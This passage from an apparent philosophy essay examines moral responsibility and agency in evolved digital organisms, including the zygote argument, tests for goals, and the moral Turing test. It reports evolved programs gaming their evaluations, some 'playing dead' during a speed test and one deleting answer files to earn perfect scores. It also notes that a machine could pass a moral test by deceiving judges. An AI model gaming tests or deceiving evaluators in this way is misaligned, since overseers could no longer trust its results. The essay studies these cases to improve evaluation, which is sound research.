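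Fischer's objection is more awkward for Gudmunsen, because Fischer agrees that history can matter. Another of Mele's characters, Beth, is an easy-going philosopher whose dean hires scientists to replace her values with those of Ann, a tireless colleague. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of doing so. Fischer thinks that someone like Beth isn't responsible, because the change bypassed her. But Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override when she made him, so Fischer takes the hard-line view that Ernie is responsible. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he discusses ordinary parents who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later, and finds those intentions completely irrelevant to Ernie's responsibility.

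Fischer also asks what we should say if Diana made the same zygote by accident. If an agent's intentions don't matter, as Gudmunsen agrees, why should it matter that there was an agent at all? Gudmunsen could reply that Diana isn't the causal source in this case. She wasn't aiming at anything, so in slightly different conditions her accident would have produced a different person. This is a good reply, but it makes intentions matter again. Diana's influence was so reliable in the original case because she wanted a certain result and would have adjusted her methods to get it.

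Mele offers a harder case, in which an electrical field changes Beth exactly as the scientists did. He thinks she loses her autonomy either way. Gudmunsen accepts that she loses it when the scientists change her but not when the field does. He compares the field to other kinds of luck, such as being born in Nazi Germany, which don't seem to remove responsibility. However, being born somewhere gives a person her first values, whereas the field wipes out values Beth already had. The same could happen to a digital organism if a fault in a memory chip rewrote its record of who had helped it. It would be strange if the organism kept authorship of its acts after the fault but lost it after a programmer made the same change. In cases like these, the overwriting seems to matter more than who or what did it.

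### The chosen seed

On Monday, a programmer starts 1,000 worlds with random seeds. We assume that their inhabitants evolve every other capacity that moral agency requires. In ten of the worlds, including world 412, an organism steals the energy of a neighbour that once saved its life, and the neighbour dies. On Tuesday, she wants to show a visitor such a betrayal, so she finds world 412 in her records and restarts it with the same seed. Every step is identical, including the thief's deliberation and the theft.

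A rough measure of the programmer's influence is how often a betrayal happens when she wants one, minus how often it happens when she doesn't. For any one of Monday's worlds, the result is 1% − 1% = 0, because the seeds were random. On Tuesday it is 100% − 0% = 100%, because she can pick a world with a betrayal or avoid one. If, in slightly different circumstances, the theft would follow the thief's decision to steal 95% of the time and would never happen without it, then the thief's decision scores 95% on both days. Agentless Sources therefore implies that the thief is the source of its act on Monday, when its decision has the higher score, and that the programmer is the source on Tuesday, when she does.

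Gudmunsen would therefore have to say that Monday's thief is to blame and Tuesday's isn't, although the two are internally identical. He could reply that many facts about a thing depend on its history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. But a banknote's value depends on an institution that cares where notes come from, and it is less clear why a difference in history that didn't affect the thief's thinking should affect what it deserves.

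The measure also makes blame depend on how accurately the programmer reads her records. If she misread them one time in ten, her score would fall to about 90%, and Tuesday's thief would become the author of the theft again. Deery and Nahmias let two equally strong sources share responsibility, which would make the change less abrupt but no easier to justify.

Gudmunsen might say instead that the programmer isn't the source even on Tuesday. The programmer chose which thief would exist again but didn't shape what it was like, just as a director who casts a tall actor doesn't make him tall. This is plausible, but it threatens his verdict on Ernie, because Diana could have searched through all the possible zygotes and brought into existence the one that suited her. It is hard to see why choosing a zygote would undermine authorship if choosing a seed doesn't.

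For Frankfurt and Watson, the two thieves are equally responsible, and Fischer should agree, since nobody overrode anything in either of them. All three must then blame a wrongdoer in full even if the programmer deliberately chose to produce that wrongdoer. They can also blame the programmer, because she knew that the neighbour would die and started the world anyway. Blaming her doesn't require blaming the wrongdoer any less.

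People who think that determinism rules out responsibility will also treat the thieves alike, but will blame neither, since the seed and the software fixed everything on both days. Mickelson reaches a similar result for a different reason. In her version of the zygote argument, Ernie's problem is *constitutive luck* rather than determinism: he did not make himself the kind of person he is. The thieves did not make themselves either, and it hardly matters whether a random draw or a programmer's wish made them what they are.

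The case favours those who treat the two thieves alike. Tuesday's choice gives us somebody else to blame, which is easily mistaken for a reason to blame the thief less. The same mistake may explain why Ernie seems innocent once we hear about Diana. Anyone who still finds his innocence obvious will prefer Gudmunsen's principle, and will have to accept that identical thieves can differ in guilt. For everyone else, evolution is at most a way of producing the capacities that responsibility requires. The lack of a designer does not make the thief more responsible, since it would be just as guilty if an engineer had written its code by hand.

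## What would count as evidence

How much blame the thief deserves depends on what it understands and what it can control. In digital evolution, its behavior can be a very misleading guide to both.

### How behaviour misleads

Charles Ofria, a co-author of the EQU experiment, once tried to stop Avida organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, and wanted to separate robustness to mutations from the advantage of speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the software paused the simulation and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the software deleted it.

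Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own stories, explains that Ofria had tested every mutant with the same inputs. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never measured how fast they copied elsewhere.

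He then varied the inputs, as in the normal environment. Next, organisms evolved that performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability q, the chance that it skips the task during the test and performs it afterwards is:

(1 − q) × q

This is highest when q is one half. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

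The software deleted fast mutants that kept copying themselves and spared those that happened to stop. Lehman and colleagues describe these organisms as "playing dead", but the organisms didn't need to represent a test or an experimenter to do this.

Faults in a simulation can also look like skill. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Some of his swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies, because the program's errors in calculating motion built up when a part moved very fast. Some of his jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Christoph Adami recalls in *Digital Evolution* that, early on, his team would leave Avida running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

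Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune ran an experiment on learning that went wrong more subtly. They gave simulated agents a series of objects to eat or leave, and every generation they changed which objects were poisonous, so that each agent would have to learn which to avoid. Some agents did very well even though their neural networks ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so an agent could succeed by eating every other object. Anyone who saw only the results would have concluded that these agents had learned to recognise poison. The researchers fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

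Lehman and colleagues selected their stories as a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common such mistakes are. The stories show that an organism can appear to have an ability for reasons its designers haven't thought of.

People are also quick to see intentions. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In one, a man fights a rival and chases a frightened girl around a room. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to another group,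 all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more.

The students were partly right to see a plan in the film, but the plan belonged to whoever had moved the cardboard shapes between exposures. In *Good intentions*, Nguyen and van Buren (2025) reported that people prefer to watch moving shapes that look goal-directed. Researchers who study the organisms they find most interesting may therefore tend to choose those that look most like agents.

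### Telling a goal from a reflex

A goal or a simple reflex could explain the climber's moves towards food equally well. An experimenter can often tell which is at work by changing the world so that the two would lead to different moves. Similarly, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, point out that an animal may avoid something because of fear, a rigid habit, difficulty in moving or sensible caution. To find out which, researchers need to know its history and see how it behaves in other situations.

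One test is to move the food and leave the signal where it was. An organism that only climbs toward the signal will keep going to it even after repeatedly finding nothing there, while one that was using the signal to find food should eventually stop following it.

Another test is to make the outcome less valuable, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, and then, away from the lever, feed it until it is full or make the food upset its stomach. When they return the rat to the lever, they give it no food, so it can't learn anything about what pressing does now. If it presses less than before, it was probably pressing to get the food. If it presses just as much, it was probably acting from habit.

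The climber's descendant with an energy counter seems to pass this test because it stops climbing towards food when the counter is high, but selection could have produced a switch for this, since its ancestors were sometimes full and sometimes hungry in every generation. A better test would devalue the food in a way its ancestors never encountered. Researchers could give the organism two kinds of food, one of which damages its code, in a place without signals, and then see which food's signal it follows afterwards.

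Blocking the usual route is useful for a similar reason. The climber would get past a short wall, since its random turns would eventually take it round the end. But it would do badly inside a U-shaped wall with the closed end towards the food, because it would have to keep moving away from the food to get out, and it turns at random as soon as the signal falls. An organism that reliably left the U and went round it to the food would be much harder to explain as a climber.

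It matters whether an individual finds the new route or the route evolves. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach evolving robots to go round them. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that, because of a bug in the game's physics, carried them straight up the walls. Selection can produce this result without any individual robot looking for a way past the wall.

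Researchers can also change an organism's internal state and see how its behavior changes. If they think the energy counter works as a desire for food, they could set it to "full" in a starving organism. If they are right, the organism should stop all its ways of seeking food, including following signals, returning to remembered places and stealing. If it stops following signals but continues to steal, the counter only switches one routine on and off.

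Finally, a digital population can leave a complete record, so researchers can trace how a behaviour arose. They can also restart the population from an earlier ancestor in a different world. An individual that copes with the change within its own lifetime has made the adjustment itself, whereas coping that appears only after hundreds of generations comes from selection.

### The organism that counted its steps

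In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) applied several of these tests to an Avida organism, though they were studying the evolution of memory, not looking for goals. Each organism had its own grid with a winding path of food. It could move one cell at a time, turn, and read the cell it was standing on. A cell contained plain food, food with a cue to turn left or right, or nothing. The organism's bonus doubled for each new cell it visited on the path, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

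Each organism received one of four paths at random. Two of the paths had only right turns, and the other two had only left turns. The researchers ran 50 populations, starting from an ancestor that could only copy itself. They thought the best possible strategy was to follow the path, take one step off the end and stop, because an organism can't detect an empty cell without entering it.

One population evolved an organism that did this on the left-turn paths but did even better on the right-turn paths. It followed the path, turned around, walked back a certain distance, and never stepped off, as if it knew where the path ended.

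Reading the program leads to a different explanation. On right-turn paths, the organism repeatedly runs a loop of 16 instructions. It turns 45 degrees to the right, reads the cell, and skips as many instructions as the number it reads. Plain food reads as 0, so the organism skips nothing, and a later instruction turns it back to face ahead. A right-turn cue reads as 2, so the organism skips the turn back and heads right. Either way, it then takes a step and adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches 128, after 127 steps, the organism leaves the loop.

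The number 128 comes from an instruction in the loop that stores its own position in the genome, not from the path. The right-turn paths on which the population evolved all had 127 steps after the third turn, so the instruction's position happened to match the length of the path.

Grabowski and colleagues then tried the organism on paths its ancestors had never encountered. When they lengthened a familiar right-turn path, it still turned back before the end and missed the remaining food. On a completely new right-turn path, which was even longer, it appeared to succeed, following the path and taking one step off the end. But it was stuck in the counting loop and never copied itself. An observer who watched only its route would have taken the mechanism's failure on the new path for a success and its normal operation on the lengthened path for a mistake.

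On the left-turn paths, the organism followed a lengthened version of a familiar path to its new end. But on an unfamiliar path, it turned the wrong way at the first turn, took a few steps over empty cells and stopped without copying itself. It could handle changes near the end of a path but not near the beginning, because its program worked only if the first turn came after two or three steps.

The researchers also disabled each instruction in turn. Of the 16 instructions in the loop, six were necessary for both kinds of path, six only for right turns, two only for left turns, and two for neither. Whether an instruction counts as necessary can depend on what the researchers measure. For example, the instruction that adds one to the counter was classed as necessary for left turns but not for right turns, where the counting is most obvious. Without it, the organism went wrong on both kinds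 of path. On a left-turn path it was trapped in the loop and couldn't copy itself, but on a right-turn path it wandered off and still copied itself, though its metabolic rate was much lower.

The lineage's history fits this explanation. The counting loop reached its final form after about 8,700 generations, in an organism that handled left-turn paths perfectly but failed on right-turn ones. Almost 900 generations later, a mutation inserted an instruction before the loop. This moved the instruction that stores its own position to site 128, and the organism could now complete right-turn paths too.

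It would be a mistake to say that this organism was trying to reach the end of the path, but its failures on new paths aren't enough to show that, because animals with goals also use mechanisms that fail in strange conditions. Some ants, for example, seem to measure distance by the number and length of their steps, so an ant whose legs suddenly changed length would presumably misjudge how far it had gone.

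The response to the mistake is more revealing. When a desert ant doesn't find its nest where it should be, it begins a systematic search. The step counter does nothing similar when it turns back too early. Searching doesn't prove that an organism has a goal, since Vickerstaff and Di Paolo evolved a simple neural model that reproduced the ants' search. But if an organism kept correcting its mistakes in ways that depended on what had gone wrong, that would be much stronger evidence that it was pursuing a goal.

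### Three levels of attribution

Even if an organism passes all these tests, we still have to decide what to conclude. Yin and Wu distinguish three levels:

- *Agentic functionality*: the system coordinates what it senses and does, without outside control, in relation to internal variables or goals.
- *Agency-like organisation*: this coordination is also part of how the system develops and maintains itself, with its own standards of better and worse, its own history, and two-way interaction with its surroundings.
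- *Genuine agency*: the system has a first-person point of view or a sense of its own agency.

They hold that artificial systems can show agentic functionality and agency-like organisation, but that genuine agency remains an open question. The step counter plausibly has agentic functionality, since its counter and its readings together control its movements. It lacks agency-like organisation because nothing on the path helps to maintain it, and the food only earns a bonus that the researchers defined.

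Yin and Wu also explain how to show that something matters to a system in a functional sense. The variable that represents it should help keep the system working, influence several kinds of action, leave the system vulnerable when disturbed, and be able to change through the system's own history. It isn't enough for a programmer to call the variable "energy" or "pain".

The energy counter of the climber's descendant would meet most of these conditions in a world where code decays. The counter tracks energy that the organism uses for repairs, it affects both movement and copying, and an organism with a false reading may fail to look for food and fall apart. But the energy level at which the organism starts looking for food is fixed at birth. If the organism could learn to start earlier after a series of famines, the counter would meet the last condition too.

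The name "genuine agency" is debatable. Yin and Wu take it from a theory in which agency requires at least minimal subjectivity. Barandiaran and his co-authors call a bacterium an agent without assuming this, so they could call an organism at the middle level a genuine agent already. The levels are still useful because they keep us from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one. For example, an organism that can find its way round a wall may not be able to compare reasons, and one that can compare reasons may not feel anything.

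### The moral Turing test

The best-known test for moral agency adapts Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a *moral Turing test*, which limits the conversation to morality. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than they would by chance.

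One problem is that judges could recognize a machine because it behaves better than people. DeBaets (2014) observes in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* that humans often behave in ways we might not accept from machines. To avoid this problem, Allen and his co-authors also described a comparative version, in which judges say whether the human or the machine is less moral. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than the human.

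The original and comparative versions of the test can give different results. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to compare moral judgements written by people with others written by the language model GPT-4. When the participants didn't know the source, they rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness, so the model passed something like the comparative test. But it failed the original test, because participants did better than chance when asked to identify the source.

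These ratings measure the quality of the answers, but they are weak evidence of how the model arrived at them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that models trained mainly on Western literature and media tend to give answers that match generally accepted moral positions. If so, a good answer may show only that the model has learned what people usually say.

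Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the test because it relies on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly but persuasively, and a machine capable of behaving better than humans might have to behave worse to avoid detection. They see an "unbridgeable gulf" between the test's method and its goal. They propose *verification* instead, designing a system so that people can see how it reasons from norms to decisions and rely on that reasoning to predict what it will do.

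This is a strong objection to using the test alone, but verification is hard to apply to evolved organisms because nobody designs their reasoning to be transparent. Researchers would have to work it out afterwards, as Grabowski and colleagues did for the step counter. That organism had only 185 instructions, yet some of them affected distant parts of the program. An organism that could discuss promises would be much harder to analyse.

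Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the moral Turing test measures how well something talks about morality, not whether it performs morally significant actions. Someone can speak well about honesty and still cheat a business partner. The reverse problem matters even more for simulated organisms, because one without language would fail the test however well it treated its neighbours.

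Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test of this kind, but only as a *sufficient* condition. Passing shows that an artificial intelligence acts morally, but failing shows nothing. This answers the worry about organisms without language, but not the worry about imitation, which is about whether passing is enough. Diane Proudfoot published a critical reply, and Bohn's *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025) responds to her.

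Some defenders give the test a more modest purpose. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) accepts that it may be inadequate for developing genuine moral agents but suggests it could help align machines with our values. For that purpose, it may not matter why a machine gives good answers, provided it reliably acts on them. But to judge whether an evolved organism is a moral agent, we need to know why it gives the answers it does.

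### Stronger signs of moral agency

DeBaets requires moral action to be *non-accidentally* directed at the good, so the agent must mean to do good and not just happen to do it while pursuing something else. She also requires the agent to understand what others need, well enough to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes in to help. This suggests looking for behaviour that would be hard to explain unless the organism was responding to a moral reason, then testing the other explanations one by one.

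The table lists four possible signs, with the most obvious rival explanation for each. These signs go well beyond what any digital organism has been shown to do.

| Sign | Rival explanation | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| It helps strangers when kinship, reward and reputation are removed | It follows a rule left over from ancestors that lived among relatives or partners | Separate the need from its usual signal, and provide a new way to help |
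| It protects one neighbour from another | It attacks thieves because they might rob it next | Make the thief harmless to it, and see whether it also attacks an organism taking back its own energy |
| It goes hungry rather than take a neighbour's energy | It avoids retaliation, or hasn't noticed the energy | Rule out retaliation, and check that it takes the same energy when nobody owns it |
| It revises a norm when given a reason | It follows the latest message or reward | Give it a bad reason in the same form, and see whether a good one changes what it does in new cases |

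Helping strangers is weaker evidence than it seems. If we put one of Waibel and colleagues' robots that had evolved to share among clones with unrelated robots, it would presumably go on sharing, because its neural network wouldn't have changed. Over many generations among unrelated robots, selection would make sharing rare. We couldn't learn from either result why the individual robot shared. Human kindness to strangers may also be left over from life in small groups, and it can still be real kindness.

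Researchers could test what the sharer's help depends on. They could make one of its healthy neighbours signal for energy, and block the signal of a starving one. They could also make energy useless to the neighbour and let the sharer save it by moving an obstacle. The sharer would fail all these tests. A descendant that checked whether its neighbour was really starving, and moved the obstacle without previous selection for doing so, would be responding to the neighbour's need rather than just to its signal.

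Protecting a third party is a stronger sign because the protector isn't involved in the original conflict. But thieves are dangerous to everyone, so selection could easily favour attacking them on sight. Researchers could therefore stage two similar-looking events, one in which an organism takes energy that a neighbour earned and one in which it takes back energy that the neighbour had just stolen from it. If the protector intervenes only in the first, it is responding to more than the movement of energy. It might still be following a simple rule about who had the energy first, so researchers would also need to test cases such as gifts and abandoned energy.

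Restraint is difficult to identify because it can look the same as inactivity. Ofria's organisms stopped copying themselves in the test, but nobody would call that moral restraint. If an organism leaves a neighbour's energy alone, researchers would first have to show that it notices the energy, can reach it and would take it if it had no owner. They would then have to rule out fear of retaliation. Even then, the organism may only be following an inflexible rule against taking from neighbours. Better evidence would be that it usually leaves the energy but takes a little when it would otherwise die and the neighbour has plenty.

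Revising a norm is probably the best sign of the four, because it is close to what we mean by responding to reasons. Suppose a population refuses to help any organism that has ever refused to help others, and researchers reveal to one member that a certain neighbour refused only because it had no energy to give. We would expect a human in that position to forgive the neighbour and to excuse others who refused for the same reason. An organism that did the same, even when forgiving used up its own energy, would have applied the reason generally. If it changed its behaviour just as readily after learning an irrelevant fact, such as the day on which the neighbour refused, it would only be responding to new information of any kind.

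Giving a reason to an organism without language can only mean putting a relevant fact where the organism can detect it. This makes the test harder to run, but it is still possible if the organism can already represent facts of that kind.

Gudmunsen's standard also requires a moral agent to respond to about as wide a range of reasons as a typical human. Success in a few situations is weak evidence of this. Suppose that an organism responds properly in 95% of all the kinds of situation that matter, and that researchers test 20 kinds at random. The chance that they see no failures is:

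0.95^20 = 0.36

An organism that goes wrong in 5% of the kinds of situation it could face has more than a one-in-three chance of a perfect record when tested on 20 kinds. With 100 kinds, the chance falls to less than 1%. These figures are correct only if the kinds are chosen at random, and researchers can only test situations they have thought of.

### Keeping the test out of the training

A test stops being good evidence once it affects which organisms reproduce. Ofria's isolated environment measured copying speed reasonably well until the software began deleting organisms based on the results. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave every program perfect marks. If researchers bred a population to pass the tests in the table, it would likewise tend to evolve the easiest way to pass.

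According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing intended his test only for machines that nobody had engineered specifically to pass it. Researchers who evolve organisms should likewise keep their moral tests separate from selection, and they should choose those tests before looking at the results. Someone who runs 1,000 worlds and reports only the one with the kindest organisms has selected for the appearance of kindness, even if selection inside the worlds did not favor it.

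Apparently moral behaviour is much easier to interpret in organisms that have never been exposed to human text, because they can't be imitating us. A language model that says it is wrong to abandon a friend may be repeating something from its training, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out for language models. Researchers can rule it out for a digital organism that goes back for a trapped neighbour in a world without any human writing, though the organism's behaviour could still be a reflex or disguised self-interest.

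Humans still influence the organism. In most of the experiments on cooperation, researchers supplied the option of helping and decided how much it reduced the helper's fitness. They can also read too much into the results, like Heider and Simmel's students. But a reward for helping contains much less information about human morality than a library does. The reward can explain why an organism helps, but not why it would distinguish a thief from an owner taking back her property, unless somebody built that distinction into the simulated world.

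Connecting the organism to a language model, as Gudmunsen suggests, would give up much of this advantage, perhaps permanently, since disconnecting the two would not remove anything the organism had learned from the model. Researchers should therefore finish testing the organism before they connect it, and keep an unconnected copy. If the copy also rescues its neighbour, at least the rescue doesn't depend on the model.

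*Black Box Deployed* (2025) answers the charge that language models only fake morality by pointing out that people often make moral judgements by intuition and invent a justification afterwards. A model that produces a sensible justification may therefore not be doing anything very different. This is a fair warning against holding machines to an idealised standard. But a woman who invents a justification for helping a child may still have helped because the child was in danger. The quality of an explanation therefore doesn't show whether a person or a model had a moral reason for acting.

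### What tests cannot settle

We can't learn from any test of behaviour whether an organism feels anything, and we may not be able to learn it from a complete record of its program either. Yin and Wu describe such a record as third-person evidence about a mechanism, which can't take the place of a first-person perspective. If Véliz is right that moral agents must be able to feel, an organism could show every sign in the table without our knowing whether it was a moral agent, though the signs could be enough if Semler is right.

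Tests also can't show which concept of agency to use, or whether an organism's norms are correct, no matter how many populations arrive at the same ones.

Even whether an organism has a goal remains slightly uncertain, because we can always make a goal fit the behaviour by adding enough strange beliefs. For example, we could say that the step counter wanted to reach the end of the path and believed that every path ended after 127 steps. It is simpler to say that the organism has a counter, because the supposed belief would have to persist through every path that proved it wrong and change only when a mutation moved an instruction.

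Some findings would count clearly against an organism's having a particular goal:

- It behaves differently when researchers change something irrelevant to the goal, such as the order in which objects appear.
- It behaves the same when they remove the outcome or make it harmful, even after it has had the chance to find out.
- It makes no attempt to correct a failure that it can detect.
- The internal state that supposedly represents the goal can be altered without changing what the organism does.

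The organism could still have goals despite these findings. A man who keeps walking to a shop that has closed down may be acting from habit, but he is still an agent. The case against agency becomes strong when the organism fails in the same way for every plausible goal and nothing it does affects whether it continues to exist.

Evidence against moral agency is easier to find. An organism isn't a moral agent if it helps in response to a signal regardless of what its neighbour needs, if no fact about others ever changes how it treats them, or if it can't hold back from anything it is inclined to do. To test it fairly, researchers should give it time to learn and put it in situations it can perceive, since people also behave badly when confused.

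Researchers could apply the same approach to the thief that appeared to deliberate before robbing the neighbour who had once saved its life. They could restart its world just before it began deliberating and remove the record of the rescue, make it more obvious that the neighbour needed the energy to survive, or switch off the deliberation. If the theft happened in exactly the same way each time, the deliberation was not controlling it, and there would be little reason to blame the thief for a decision that had no effect.
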